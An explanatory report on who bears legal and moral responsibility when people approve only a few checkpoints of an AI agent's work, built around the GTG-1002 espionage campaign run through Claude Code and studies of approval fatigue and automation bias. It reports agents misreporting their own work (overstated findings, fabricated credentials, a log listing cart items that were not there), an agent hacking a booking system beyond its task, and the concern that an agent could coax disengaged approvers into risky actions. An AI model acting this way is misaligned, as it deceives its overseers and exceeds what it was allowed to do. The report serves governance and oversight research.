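# Legal and moral responsibility when people approve only a few steps of an AI agent's work

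## When people approve only a few steps of what an AI agent does

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking many actions on its own, using tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment service. Many agents stop at checkpoints until a person approves, changes or refuses the next step. Between checkpoints, an agent may run for hours with nobody watching. When the result is a crime or an injury, somebody has to decide who is guilty and who pays. The person who gave the approvals saw only part of the work, the organisation that deployed the agent may have seen none of it, and the company that built the model probably did not know the job existed.

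In most jurisdictions, an AI agent cannot be legally responsible for what it does, because only a legal person (a human being, a company or another body with legal standing) can owe duties, pay damages or have the kind of intent that a crime requires. Liability therefore has to fall on a legal person, according to Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss*, but which one is far from settled. In December 2026, Rossini still found "essential legal liability gaps", especially for the developers of models, in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*

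### The GTG-1002 campaign

One real case is an espionage operation run through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it labelled GTG-1002. The main account is Anthropic's full report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which it published in November alongside a shorter post of the same title.

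The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as searching, testing, breaking in and sorting what it found. People stepped in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each campaign.

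They chose the targets at the outset. After that, they approved three kinds of step:

- moving from reconnaissance (mapping a target's systems) to exploitation (using a weakness to get in);
- using stolen login credentials to go deeper into a network;
- settling what data to take and what to keep.

Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, gave Congress much the same list in December 2025. His written testimony, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), describes the need for a human operator at these points as one of the campaign's "critical limitations".

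Anthropic's own examples suggest that people did not authorise every serious step before the agent took it. In its example of a break-in, the agent finds a weakness and prepares a way in, a person reviews the findings and approves, and the agent enters. In its example of data theft, a person reviews the findings and approves the final selection only after the agent has entered a database with stolen credentials, downloaded the results to a "local system" and written a summary. It is unclear whether that local system lay inside the victim's network. If it lay outside, the person was approving a theft that had already happened. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic limits the human role in approving credentials to reviewing the stolen ones and authorising access to "particularly sensitive systems", which suggests that the agent used the rest without asking.

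The four to six decisions may also have come from more than one person. Claude kept ongoing records of each campaign so that one operator could hand it to another, and Anthropic saw signs that the group later passed its access on to other teams. Someone who takes over a campaign at the fifth decision is in a different position from the colleague who picked the target.

### How small the human share was

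Anthropic published timings for two episodes, a break-in and a database extraction. Dividing the human minutes by the combined human and AI minutes gives the human share of the time.

| Episode | AI time | Human time | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and breaking in | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | 0.8% (2 minutes against 4 hours) | 14.3% (10 minutes against 1 hour) |
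| Extracting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | 1.4% (5 minutes against 6 hours) | 14.3% (20 minutes against 2 hours) |

People's share of the time was therefore roughly 1 to 14%. The low figure pairs the shortest review with the longest run, and the high figure pairs the longest review with the shortest run. Reviews and runs probably didn't pair up that way. If short reviews went with short runs and long reviews with long ones, the share was between 3 and 5%.

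That is well under the 10 to 20% of "total effort" that Anthropic ascribes to the human operators, but the two figures do not measure the same thing. The timings leave out the work people did to choose the targets and build the software framework that drove the agent, which was presumably substantial. "Effort" also has no stated unit. Claude's 80 to 90% is a share of "tactical work" in the full report, of "the campaign" in the post, and of "campaign tasks" in Graham's written testimony. Graham also gave a preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human manager, which would make the human share one in eleven, or about 9%.

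Claude's errors complicate the sum further. It frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data, for instance by reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. Anthropic concluded that the operators had to validate every claimed result with care. It is hard to see how anyone does that for hours of work in two to ten minutes. Either the checking took place outside the published timings, in which case the human share was larger than the table suggests, or the operators sometimes approved without it. The published evidence does not settle which. (How closely people in general read what they approve is something researchers have measured directly.)

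The AI made "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The first version of Anthropic's post said it made thousands of requests per second, and that figure still circulates even though the company corrected it the next day. The wrong figure is at least several hundred times too high, but the difference hardly matters for a human supervisor. At two actions a second, an agent takes 7,200 actions in an hour, which is more than anyone can read in ten minutes.

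Outside specialists also doubted the 80 to 90% figure, and several of them spoke to Live Science for *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, described "a hybrid model" in which the AI did the technical work "while humans supervised critical decisions". She thought it hard to chain complex phases of an attack together without people checking the results. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible but thought the overall account was likely overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks themselves trivial and said the novelty was the orchestration, which the AI had largely driven by itself. According to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was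 hijacked*, some researchers suspected marketing. The House Committee on Homeland Security announced the December hearing in *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), whose headline uses the label "AI-assisted, partially autonomous", which is more cautious than Anthropic's.

Some of this scepticism is fair. Anthropic inferred its percentage from the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, and did not publish the counts behind it. Later evidence weakens the doubt about whether an AI could do such work at all. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, reports that the operating model of the GTG-1002 campaign had spread to every class of actor the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. People stayed involved "by setting the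 targets of attacks and reviewing exfiltration" (the removal of data). That description omits the two approvals in between, for breaking in and for using stolen credentials. The omission may only be brevity, but it would fit a trend towards fewer checkpoints. The company picked its cases for being notable, so they are weak evidence about ordinary misuse.

The exact percentage matters less to responsibility than the dispute over it suggests. Anthropic and the sceptics both describe people making a few large decisions and a machine doing most of the work in between. Live Science's article lists blurred responsibility among the dangers of this arrangement, but that seems overstated in the GTG-1002 case. The operators chose whom to spy on, built the tools and decided what to steal, and their guilt would look the same whether the AI had done half the work or nearly all of it. Responsibility becomes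 less clear when the person approving the AI's steps is not the one who planned the operation.

### Who stands at the checkpoint

This report distinguishes three roles. The approver is the person who decides at a checkpoint, whether or not that person set the goal. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work for its own purposes. The provider is the company that develops the model or agent and supplies it to others. In the 2025 campaign, the state-sponsored group was the deployer, its operators were the approvers and Anthropic was the provider. In an office, the approver might be a clerk, the deployer the clerk's employer and the provider an outside software company. A private person who uses an agent at home is both approver and deployer.

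Suppose an agent working for a small company stops at a checkpoint and asks for permission to import 4,000 customer contacts. Its summary describes them as "gathered from partner sources", but the agent took them from a competitor's private system.

One possible approver is a sales manager who planned this. The manager told the agent to target the competitor, knows where the contacts came from, and approves the import because it completes the plan. GTG-1002's operators were approvers of this kind.

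Another approver, a clerk who had no part in any plan, suspects it after noticing that the list contains the competitor's internal account numbers. The clerk could open the agent's log to find out, but clicks "approve" without doing so.

A third clerk sees only the summary and approves it as usual, because nothing in it looks odd and importing contacts is a routine task.

The click, the time it took, and the agent's share of the work are the same in each case. Someone who judged responsibility from the activity log alone would have to treat the manager and the two clerks alike, and hardly anyone thinks they are alike.

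Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a real person with a harmless aim, an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer. By that account, the user supplied only the goal. The stakes were low, but they would not be if an agent did the same to a hospital's appointment system.

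An approver's knowledge can also change during a campaign. Someone who sees an ordinary summary at the first checkpoint may have good reason for suspicion by the third and be close to certain by the fifth. In a campaign with four to six decision points, the question of what the approver knew therefore arises at each one, and the answers may differ.

### The legal terms

Most crimes have two elements: a wrongful act (or a failure to act) and mens rea, the guilty state of mind that the crime in question requires. According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for practising lawyers, the exceptions that need only the act are rare. Clicking "approve" can be the act, or part of it. Nearly all the difficulty is in the state of mind, which comes in grades. The Model Penal Code, an American template on which many state legislatures have drawn, has four of them, and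 English lawyers work with a similar ladder:

- purpose: the person acts in order to bring about the conduct or result (English lawyers speak of intention, which is somewhat wider);
- knowledge: the person is aware of the relevant facts, or practically certain of the result;
- recklessness: the person is aware of a serious and unjustified risk and goes ahead anyway;
- negligence: the person is unaware of such a risk, but a reasonable person in the same position would have noticed it.

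The sales manager acts with purpose. The clerk who saw the account numbers is at least arguably reckless, and a prosecutor might try to prove knowledge through wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact one believes is probably true. The clerk who saw the bland summary lacks purpose, knowledge and recklessness, but is negligent if a careful person would have asked about the "partner sources". Negligence is seldom enough for a serious crime, though it is the usual basis for a civil claim.

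According to Just Security's guide, most ordinary American criminal statutes require that defendants knew the facts that made their conduct criminal, but not that they knew it was unlawful. An approver who knows that the list came from a competitor's private system therefore gains little by claiming not to know computer-crime law.

In criminal law, a principal is the person treated as having committed the crime, while an accomplice is guilty because they helped or encouraged someone else's crime. American courts typically require a more demanding mental state for an accomplice than for a principal. To be guilty of aiding and abetting, the helper must intentionally do something to further the crime and want it to succeed; merely knowing about it is not enough. A helper who meets these conditions is punishable as a principal under the federal aiding and abetting statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2, despite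 having a lesser role. England's Accessories and Abettors Act 1861 also makes accomplices punishable as principals.

These two terms fit AI agents awkwardly. An accomplice assists someone else's crime, but an AI agent without legal personality commits no crime, so if the approver is the only human involved, it is not obvious whom the approver could have been helping. Under the old doctrine of innocent agency, which addresses a related problem, a person who commits a crime through someone not guilty of it counts as the principal.

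Vicarious liability makes a person or company liable for someone else's wrong because of their relationship, even if the person or company was not at fault. The standard example is an employer who has to pay for the damage when a delivery driver is careless on the job. Criminal law in the United States has a similar rule. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court held that a company can be guilty of crimes that its employees commit within the scope of their work and at least partly for its benefit. Judges developed these rules for human employees, and an AI agent may not count as an employee.

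The last distinction is between criminal guilt and civil damages. A criminal conviction punishes the offender, and the prosecution has to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. Guilt is not divided among offenders, so if two people rob a shop together, both are guilty of the robbery, even if one only held the door. A civil claim compensates the victim, and the claimant usually needs to show only that the case is more likely true than not. Courts can also divide the damages among those responsible. As Axios notes, several parties may be responsible for an agent's harm, including the maker of the model. A central dispute is whether companies should be strictly liable, meaning liable for any harm their agents cause, or liable only when they failed to take reasonable precautions.

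### Work and guilt

These definitions suggest that a person's guilt is not proportional to their share of the work, a claim that can be tested against the law and the evidence. None of the grades of mens rea refers to how much of the work a person did. Just Security's guide states that using AI to commit a crime leaves the user's criminal responsibility unchanged, just as a human accomplice's help would not reduce the guilt of the principal.

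Dividing guilt by share of labour would lead to odd results. In the GTG-1002 campaign, 80 to 90% of the guilt would belong to Claude, which cannot bear any, or would pass to Anthropic, which banned the accounts when it found out. The operators would bear only the remaining 10 to 20%, and could reduce their share further by removing an approval step. A provider can be complicit in what its users do, but on grounds other than how much of the work its product did.

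In 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but they charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device and later pleaded guilty. Although the car was driving itself, the driver still had the task of watching the road, and the driver's guilt came from that task. Whether someone who approves an AI agent's steps is similarly responsible depends largely on how closely their task resembles the driver's. A backup driver has a single, well-understood duty and a clear view through the windscreen, while an approver may have a two-line summary and no instructions about what to look for.

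The proposition still needs testing, because the amount of work a person did can matter indirectly. Someone who spent two minutes on a campaign that ran for four hours may not have known what it contained, and the less a person did, the harder it is for a prosecutor to prove that they knew. In a civil case, a judge may have to put a figure on each party's responsibility, and what each of them did is part of the evidence. If guilt does not depend on who did the work, and the person who approved it did not know enough to be guilty, as with the clerk with the bland summary, then nobody may be guilty of a harm for which someone seems to deserve blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Whether approvals of this sort create one depends in part on how much people look at before they click "approve".

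## How closely people examine what they approve

Law and morality both treat an approval as a decision. A manager who signs off a payment has chosen to make it, and can expect to answer for what they knew at the time. Clicking "approve" at an agent's checkpoint may be a similar choice, or it may be closer to dismissing a cookie banner. Organisations often keep a person involved so that somebody is responsible if things go wrong. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on people who oversee automated systems, concludes that in such cases designers have to give overseers the knowledge and control that moral responsibility requires. Several recent studies measured how much approvers notice, and in most of them approvers did poorly.

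### One dangerous prompt

The largest study is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August. The company hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Approving it did nothing, because only the text had changed.)

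The testers caught the command 13.6% of the time (143 of 1,053). Auto mode, a classifier that reviews an agent's actions in the user's place, blocked 89% of the same commands (937). Testers refused the command about 17% of the time when they met it early in a session, and about 5% of the time when they had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic attributes this sort of decline to approval fatigue, the loss of attention as approval requests accumulate. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Perplexity and Anthropic regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability of asking people to approve every action. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A long run of approvals may therefore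 reflect habit or time pressure rather than growing trust.

The 13.6% figure has several limits. Anthropic published it to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would have done them little harm, and they worked only on coding. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text, but Willison (2026), a software developer who wrote about the study under the same title, quotes a chart caption that describes them as "paid developers". Whether they were developers matters because someone who cannot read a command is unlikely to see that it is dangerous.

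Fatigue may not explain the whole fall from 17% to 5% either. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and someone who clicks without reading gets through 50 prompts sooner than someone who reads. Anthropic does not say whether it randomised the position of the command.

The comparison is also with an average reviewer rather than a careful one. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic engineering post, reports that the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic warned in the post that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and it gave similar advice in August.

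### Why people miss rare dangers

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in airport baggage screening and radiology, where people search for things that are rarely there. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people missed about 10% of targets when targets were common and 30 to 40% or more when they were rare. Their ability to tell targets from other things changed little, but they became more willing to answer "nothing there". Earlier studies found much the same pattern in professionals as in novices.

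Part of the explanation may be boredom. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a T among Ls and stopped them at intervals to ask whether they were thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the target was rare. Looking for a letter is different from reading a command, but even in the "rare" condition the target appeared in 10% of trials, which is much more often than one dangerous command in 50 prompts.

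Reading a prompt carefully would not always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports and found that human review had contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the user's files. A short, routine-looking command can run a script whose contents the approver never sees. Someone who read every word on the screen before approving such a command is in a different moral position from someone who read nothing.

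### Many small approvals or a few large ones

According to Anthropic, people approve 97% of prompts about individual actions in ordinary use of Claude Code. That rate alone does not show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if one in a hundred deserved a refusal. However, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents to them.

People seem to consider a plan more carefully than the fortieth request to run a command, which looks encouraging for arrangements with a few important checkpoints, such as the four to six decisions in the GTG-1002 campaign. But a plan also gives people more to disagree with. A user may reject one because it is too ambitious or would take too long, without having looked for anything dangerous. The 39% measures disagreement, and Anthropic does not report how many harmful plans people caught.

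*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people used an AI assistant for everyday tasks, some of them financially risky. Of the 121 who could edit the assistant's plans, 104 changed at least one. Their edits improved one plan that began with an error, but on average the edited plans were slightly worse than the originals, because people also changed correct plans. Many participants trusted the flawed plans whether or not they could edit them.

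People do much better when the problem is common and the prompt is in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of errands. One group of 34 approved or refused each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They blocked these excessive actions 59.6% of the time, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study, although they spent only about eight seconds on each decision.

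Approval rates depended heavily on the action. Only 20.6% of people let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, while 88.2% let it phone the airport to confirm a flight. Neither action was part of the task, but an unrequested phone call is unlikely to do much harm, and some of these approvals may have been sensible. Yan's figure therefore measures how well people keep an agent to its instructions, which differs somewhat from how well they spot danger.

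Yan's experiment also gives reason to doubt that fewer prompts mean better answers. Another group of 35 people set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided everything one at a time. The comparison is imperfect because people's own rules determined which prompts they saw. Still, a person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. Participants felt highly in control under every design.

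*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest laboratory match to a handful of substantial checkpoints. The researchers gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the visible checks and could be found only by reading, reasoning or extra testing. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality, but they missed the defect in 43 of 71 cases (61%). In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

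Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. More experienced programmers did better, but frequent users of AI agents did not. By comparison, GTG-1002's operators spent two to ten minutes on a break-in.

A few large checkpoints are probably better than hundreds of small ones when the danger is visible, because the approver is less tired and has more information. They help much less when the agent's work looks finished and correct.

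### What experienced users do

Many people respond to approval fatigue by giving up approvals. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, found that newer users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from about 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

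Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, with new users approving steps beforehand and experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs redirecting. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, also describes oversight as a set of practices that begins with configuration and planning, rather than a single act of approval. An investigator who counted only approval clicks would therefore miss some of the supervision.

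But the interruption figures are weak evidence that people watch closely. Even experienced users didn't interrupt about 91% of turns, and someone who no longer approves steps in advance has more reason to interrupt later. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Neither figure measures how often people stopped something harmful.

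On Anthropic's public interface for developers, human involvement was also lower on harder work. People were involved in some form in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic used Claude to make these classifications and could not see reviews that took place in its customers' own systems.

By August, Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Other companies are also designing their products to require approval less often. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that only about 7% of chats in its automatic review mode interrupt the user even once, so the user usually approves nothing after the opening request.

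### When the agent's account looks right

Fatigue explains why people stop reading, but automation bias can mislead even those who keep reading. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people correcting an AI system's suggestions were less likely to fix a wrong one when fixing it took extra effort. Refusing an agent's request often takes extra effort too, because the approver then has to work out what should happen instead.

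Training does not seem to remove the problem. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's advice. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

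Experience helps more, but wrong suggestions still mislead experienced people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

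The pattern extends to decisions with no single right answer. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports an experiment in which human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were equally likely to follow an AI programmed to be fair and one that was not.

Agents add a further difficulty because they usually write the descriptions of their own work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant, who was ordering a pizza with side dishes, read and believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart held only two.

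The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had been reasonable. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that the usual summaries of steps create "an illusion of accountability". The samples were small, but the finding fits the case of the clerk with the bland summary, whose only evidence about the agent's conduct was a sentence the agent had written.

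### Five checkpoints

Suppose an agent's scheme involves five approval prompts, and the approver catches a problem 13.6% of the time when a prompt shows it. If only one prompt shows the problem, the approver misses it about 86% of the time, however many other steps they approve. If all five show it and each chance of catching it is independent, the approver misses it every time with probability 0.864⁵, or about 48%.

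The answer depends heavily on the detection rate, and the studies give very different ones:

| Detection rate at one checkpoint | Problem missed if one prompt shows it | Problem missed if all five show it, with independent catches |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (dangerous command after 50 or more prompts) | 95% | 77% |
| 13.6% (dangerous command, average tester) | 86% | 48% |
| 17% (dangerous command early in a session) | 83% | 39% |
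| 39% (hidden defect in code) | 61% | 8% |
| 60% (overreach described in plain language) | 40% | 1% |

The last column is probably too optimistic, because the catches are unlikely to be independent. Anthropic's experiment can't show whether they are, since each tester saw only one dangerous prompt. The catch rate would be 13.6% if everyone had roughly a one-in-seven chance of noticing each time. It would also be 13.6% if about one person in seven always noticed and the rest never did, in which case the miss rate would stay at 86% even with five checkpoints. If half of all reviewers never noticed and the other half had a 27.2% chance each time, the average would still be 13.6%, and the chance of missing all five would be about 60%.

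An approver who misses an error at one checkpoint may be more likely to miss errors at later ones. Someone who is tired or distracted at the second checkpoint may well still be so at the third. The agent may also repeat the same misleading description at every stage, so that later checks reveal nothing new. And people may assume that any earlier mistake would already have been noticed. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of where to place checkpoints, participants in three trials failed to find an agent's original error because the agent had kept working and they expected it to correct itself.

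Some dangers are also harder for any reviewer to see. Anthropic's published counts imply that its testers caught 137 of the 937 commands the classifier blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 it allowed (5%). Adding a human reviewer to an automated one therefore protects less than one would expect from multiplying their separate miss rates.

People also seem to check more closely just after a visible failure. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The samples are very small, and over the whole experiment it made no difference whether the hidden defect came before or after the visible failure.

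Their totals also give some evidence that catching one defect was independent of catching the other. Of the 35 participants with a usable result for both hidden defects, 6 caught both, 16 caught one and 13 caught neither. If the catches had been independent, the expected numbers would have been about 5, 18 and 12. So there is little sign of a careful minority who notice everything. But the two defects were unrelated, and participants saw how their earlier solutions had performed before they encountered the second. By contrast, five prompts about the same scheme, all relying on the agent's own account, have much more in common.

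A scheme can also become more obvious as it goes on, which would help the approver at later checkpoints, but by then it may be too late. If the agent copies the competitor's customer list after the second approval, catching the scheme at the fifth won't undo that. Even if the approver has an independent 13.6% chance of catching a problem at each checkpoint, the chance that it gets past the first two is about 75%.

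## Autonomy levels and what they say about responsibility

Approvers who see little of an agent's work and make few decisions about it have little control over what the agent does. One response is to shift some of their liability to the company that made the agent so independent. A court would then need a way to tell how independent the agent was. Since the 1970s, engineers have published scales that grade how much a machine does without a person. Each grade is called an autonomy level.

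### From undersea vehicles to cars

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised a ten-level scale in 1978 for undersea vehicles that people operate from a distance. At the bottom, a person makes every decision. At the top, the computer decides whether to do a job and whether to tell anyone about it. Three levels in the middle are the most relevant to checkpoints:

- at level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if a person approves;
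- at level 6, it announces the action in time for a person to stop it;
- at level 7, it acts first and tells the person afterwards.

The scale grades a single decision, not a whole job.

Since 2014, SAE International, an engineering standards body, has published six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5. Up to level 2, a person has to supervise the car throughout. At level 3, the person can stop watching the road but must take over when prompted. At level 4, the car can bring itself to a safe stop if nobody responds, but it drives itself only in certain conditions. Level 5 has no such restriction.

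In a 2022 joint report on self-driving vehicles, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission found that even people working in the field disagreed about what each of these levels covered. SAE describes its scale as "technical rather than legal", and a car's level is based on what its designers intended, not on test results.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade AI agents on five levels by the role left to the user. They illustrate each level with the same agent and the same request, for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy.

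| Level | User's role | Who does what | The agent's work on the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps on request | Suggests search terms and summarises what the user is reading |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time | Reads the literature while the user analyses the data |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's expertise and preferences | Asks which areas to explore and revises its work after comments |
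| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a consequential action signed off | Chooses a format and asks the user to confirm it |
| 5 | Observer | The agent decides everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off | Delivers a finished report |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, because the model, its tools and the request stay the same at every level. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it has to consult its user before each action, while a simple one that runs calculations in the background all day can have high autonomy. This matters for responsibility because somebody chose the agent's level of autonomy.

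The labels are easy to misread because the same one can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of autonomy scales, also describes one by Morris and colleagues whose levels are named after the AI's role. On that scale, "consultant" is level 2 and means that the AI advises a person. On Feng and colleagues' scale, it is level 3 and means that the person advises the AI. A contract that promised "a level 3 agent" would therefore have to name the scale.

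A low autonomy level does not guarantee human supervision either, because Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI agent. An agent that consulted a second agent about every step could be at level 2 or 3 with no person involved.

A long job with only a handful of approvals is typical of level 4. Feng and colleagues think this level suits work with many low-stakes decisions, but they also list its unsolved problems. Users may start to approve requests without checking them. An agent whose aims conflict with the user's could exploit that by gradually persuading a disengaged user to approve risky actions. An agent may also not recognise which actions are consequential enough to ask about.

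They also argue that a level 4 agent is about as risky as a level 5 agent if it needs only a simple approval to produce the same result. The measurements of approvers support this, since most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command.

### Grading the GTG-1002 campaign

The people behind GTG-1002 chose the targets and then approved a few steps, so the campaign as a whole is level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. Individual parts of the campaign range from level 1 to level 5.

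| Part of the campaign | Feng and colleagues | Sheridan and Verplank |
|---|---|---|
| The whole campaign | 4 (approver) | No single level, because the scale grades one decision at a time |
| Choosing the targets | 1 (operator) | 1 |
| Reconnaissance between checkpoints | 5 (observer), in practice | 7 |
| Breaking in after a person's review | 4 (approver) | 5 |
| Using an ordinary stolen password, apparently without asking | 5 (observer), in practice | 7 or higher |
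| Settling what data to keep | 4 if the operators only confirmed the agent's selection, 3 if they reshaped it | 5 or lower |

The words "in practice" are needed because the operators could presumably have intervened between checkpoints, while the user of a true level 5 agent can only switch it off.

The operators could accurately be graded as mere observers based on the stolen password, or as fully in charge based on the choice of target. A defence lawyer could cite the first grade and a prosecutor the second. But the operators' guilt depends on whether they wanted the break-ins, which neither scale measures.

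The campaign also shows that the provider does not always set the autonomy level. The group that deployed Claude built the software framework that drove it, so the group had at least a large part in deciding when the agent continued and when it stopped for human input.

### Should liability follow control?

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, proposes a five-level scale for deciding who should pay when an agent causes harm. It covers civil but not criminal liability.

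The argument begins with negligence, which makes people liable for harm they could have prevented with reasonable care. People can take care only over things they can influence. As an agent becomes more autonomous, its user influences less of what it does, while the companies that built it still control its design and safeguards, so they are better placed to prevent harm. Making them pay for more of the harm compensates the victim and gives the companies a reason to build safer agents.

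On this basis, the user bears most of the liability at levels 1 and 2, and developers bear more at level 5. Levels 3 and 4 are less clear. According to the summary of Interface's brief, responsibility starts to move towards developers at level 3, but according to the main text, the user is still clearly in charge at that level and liability moves only at level 4. Interface considers strict liability potentially suitable for level 5, but for level 4 only if checks such as approval of plans and transactions don't reduce the risk enough.

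These levels differ from Feng and colleagues' because they also depend on how general an agent's functions are and how much access it has to outside tools. Interface counts everyone who shaped the agent as a developer, including whoever supplied the software around the model. In the GTG-1002 campaign, that would include the spies, so moving liability from user to developer would move some of it back to the same people.

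Interface expects its scheme to encourage developers to add approval points, because they would rather build a level 3 or 4 agent than face the higher standard at level 5. That could backfire, because if a checkpoint lowers an agent's level, a provider can pass liability back to its users by adding a prompt that most of them will click through. Given the measured catch rates, such a prompt may give users much more liability than control.

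### The reward for not watching

A simple rule that less control means less liability would give users, too, an incentive to give up control. Suppose two firms use the same agent to place advertisements. One pays a clerk to check each advertisement, and the other switches the checks off. The agent then publishes the same fraudulent claim for both. Under this rule, the firm with the clerk would owe more because it had more control.

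*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) collects several versions of this objection. Oliver (2021), writing about agency law, warned that operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate". Ayres and Balkin argue that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not reduce a person's duty of care. Some legislation already stops defendants from pleading that an AI acted autonomously.

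Interface accepts much of this. It warns that users might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly if they expected to be "off the hook", and argues that they should remain responsible for choosing an agent and overseeing it. This changes the theory substantially, because the user's liability would depend partly on the control they had when they decided how much to supervise, and not only on their control at the moment of the harm. Users often make that decision themselves, as experienced users of Claude Code do when they switch on full automatic approval, so a high autonomy level may count against them.

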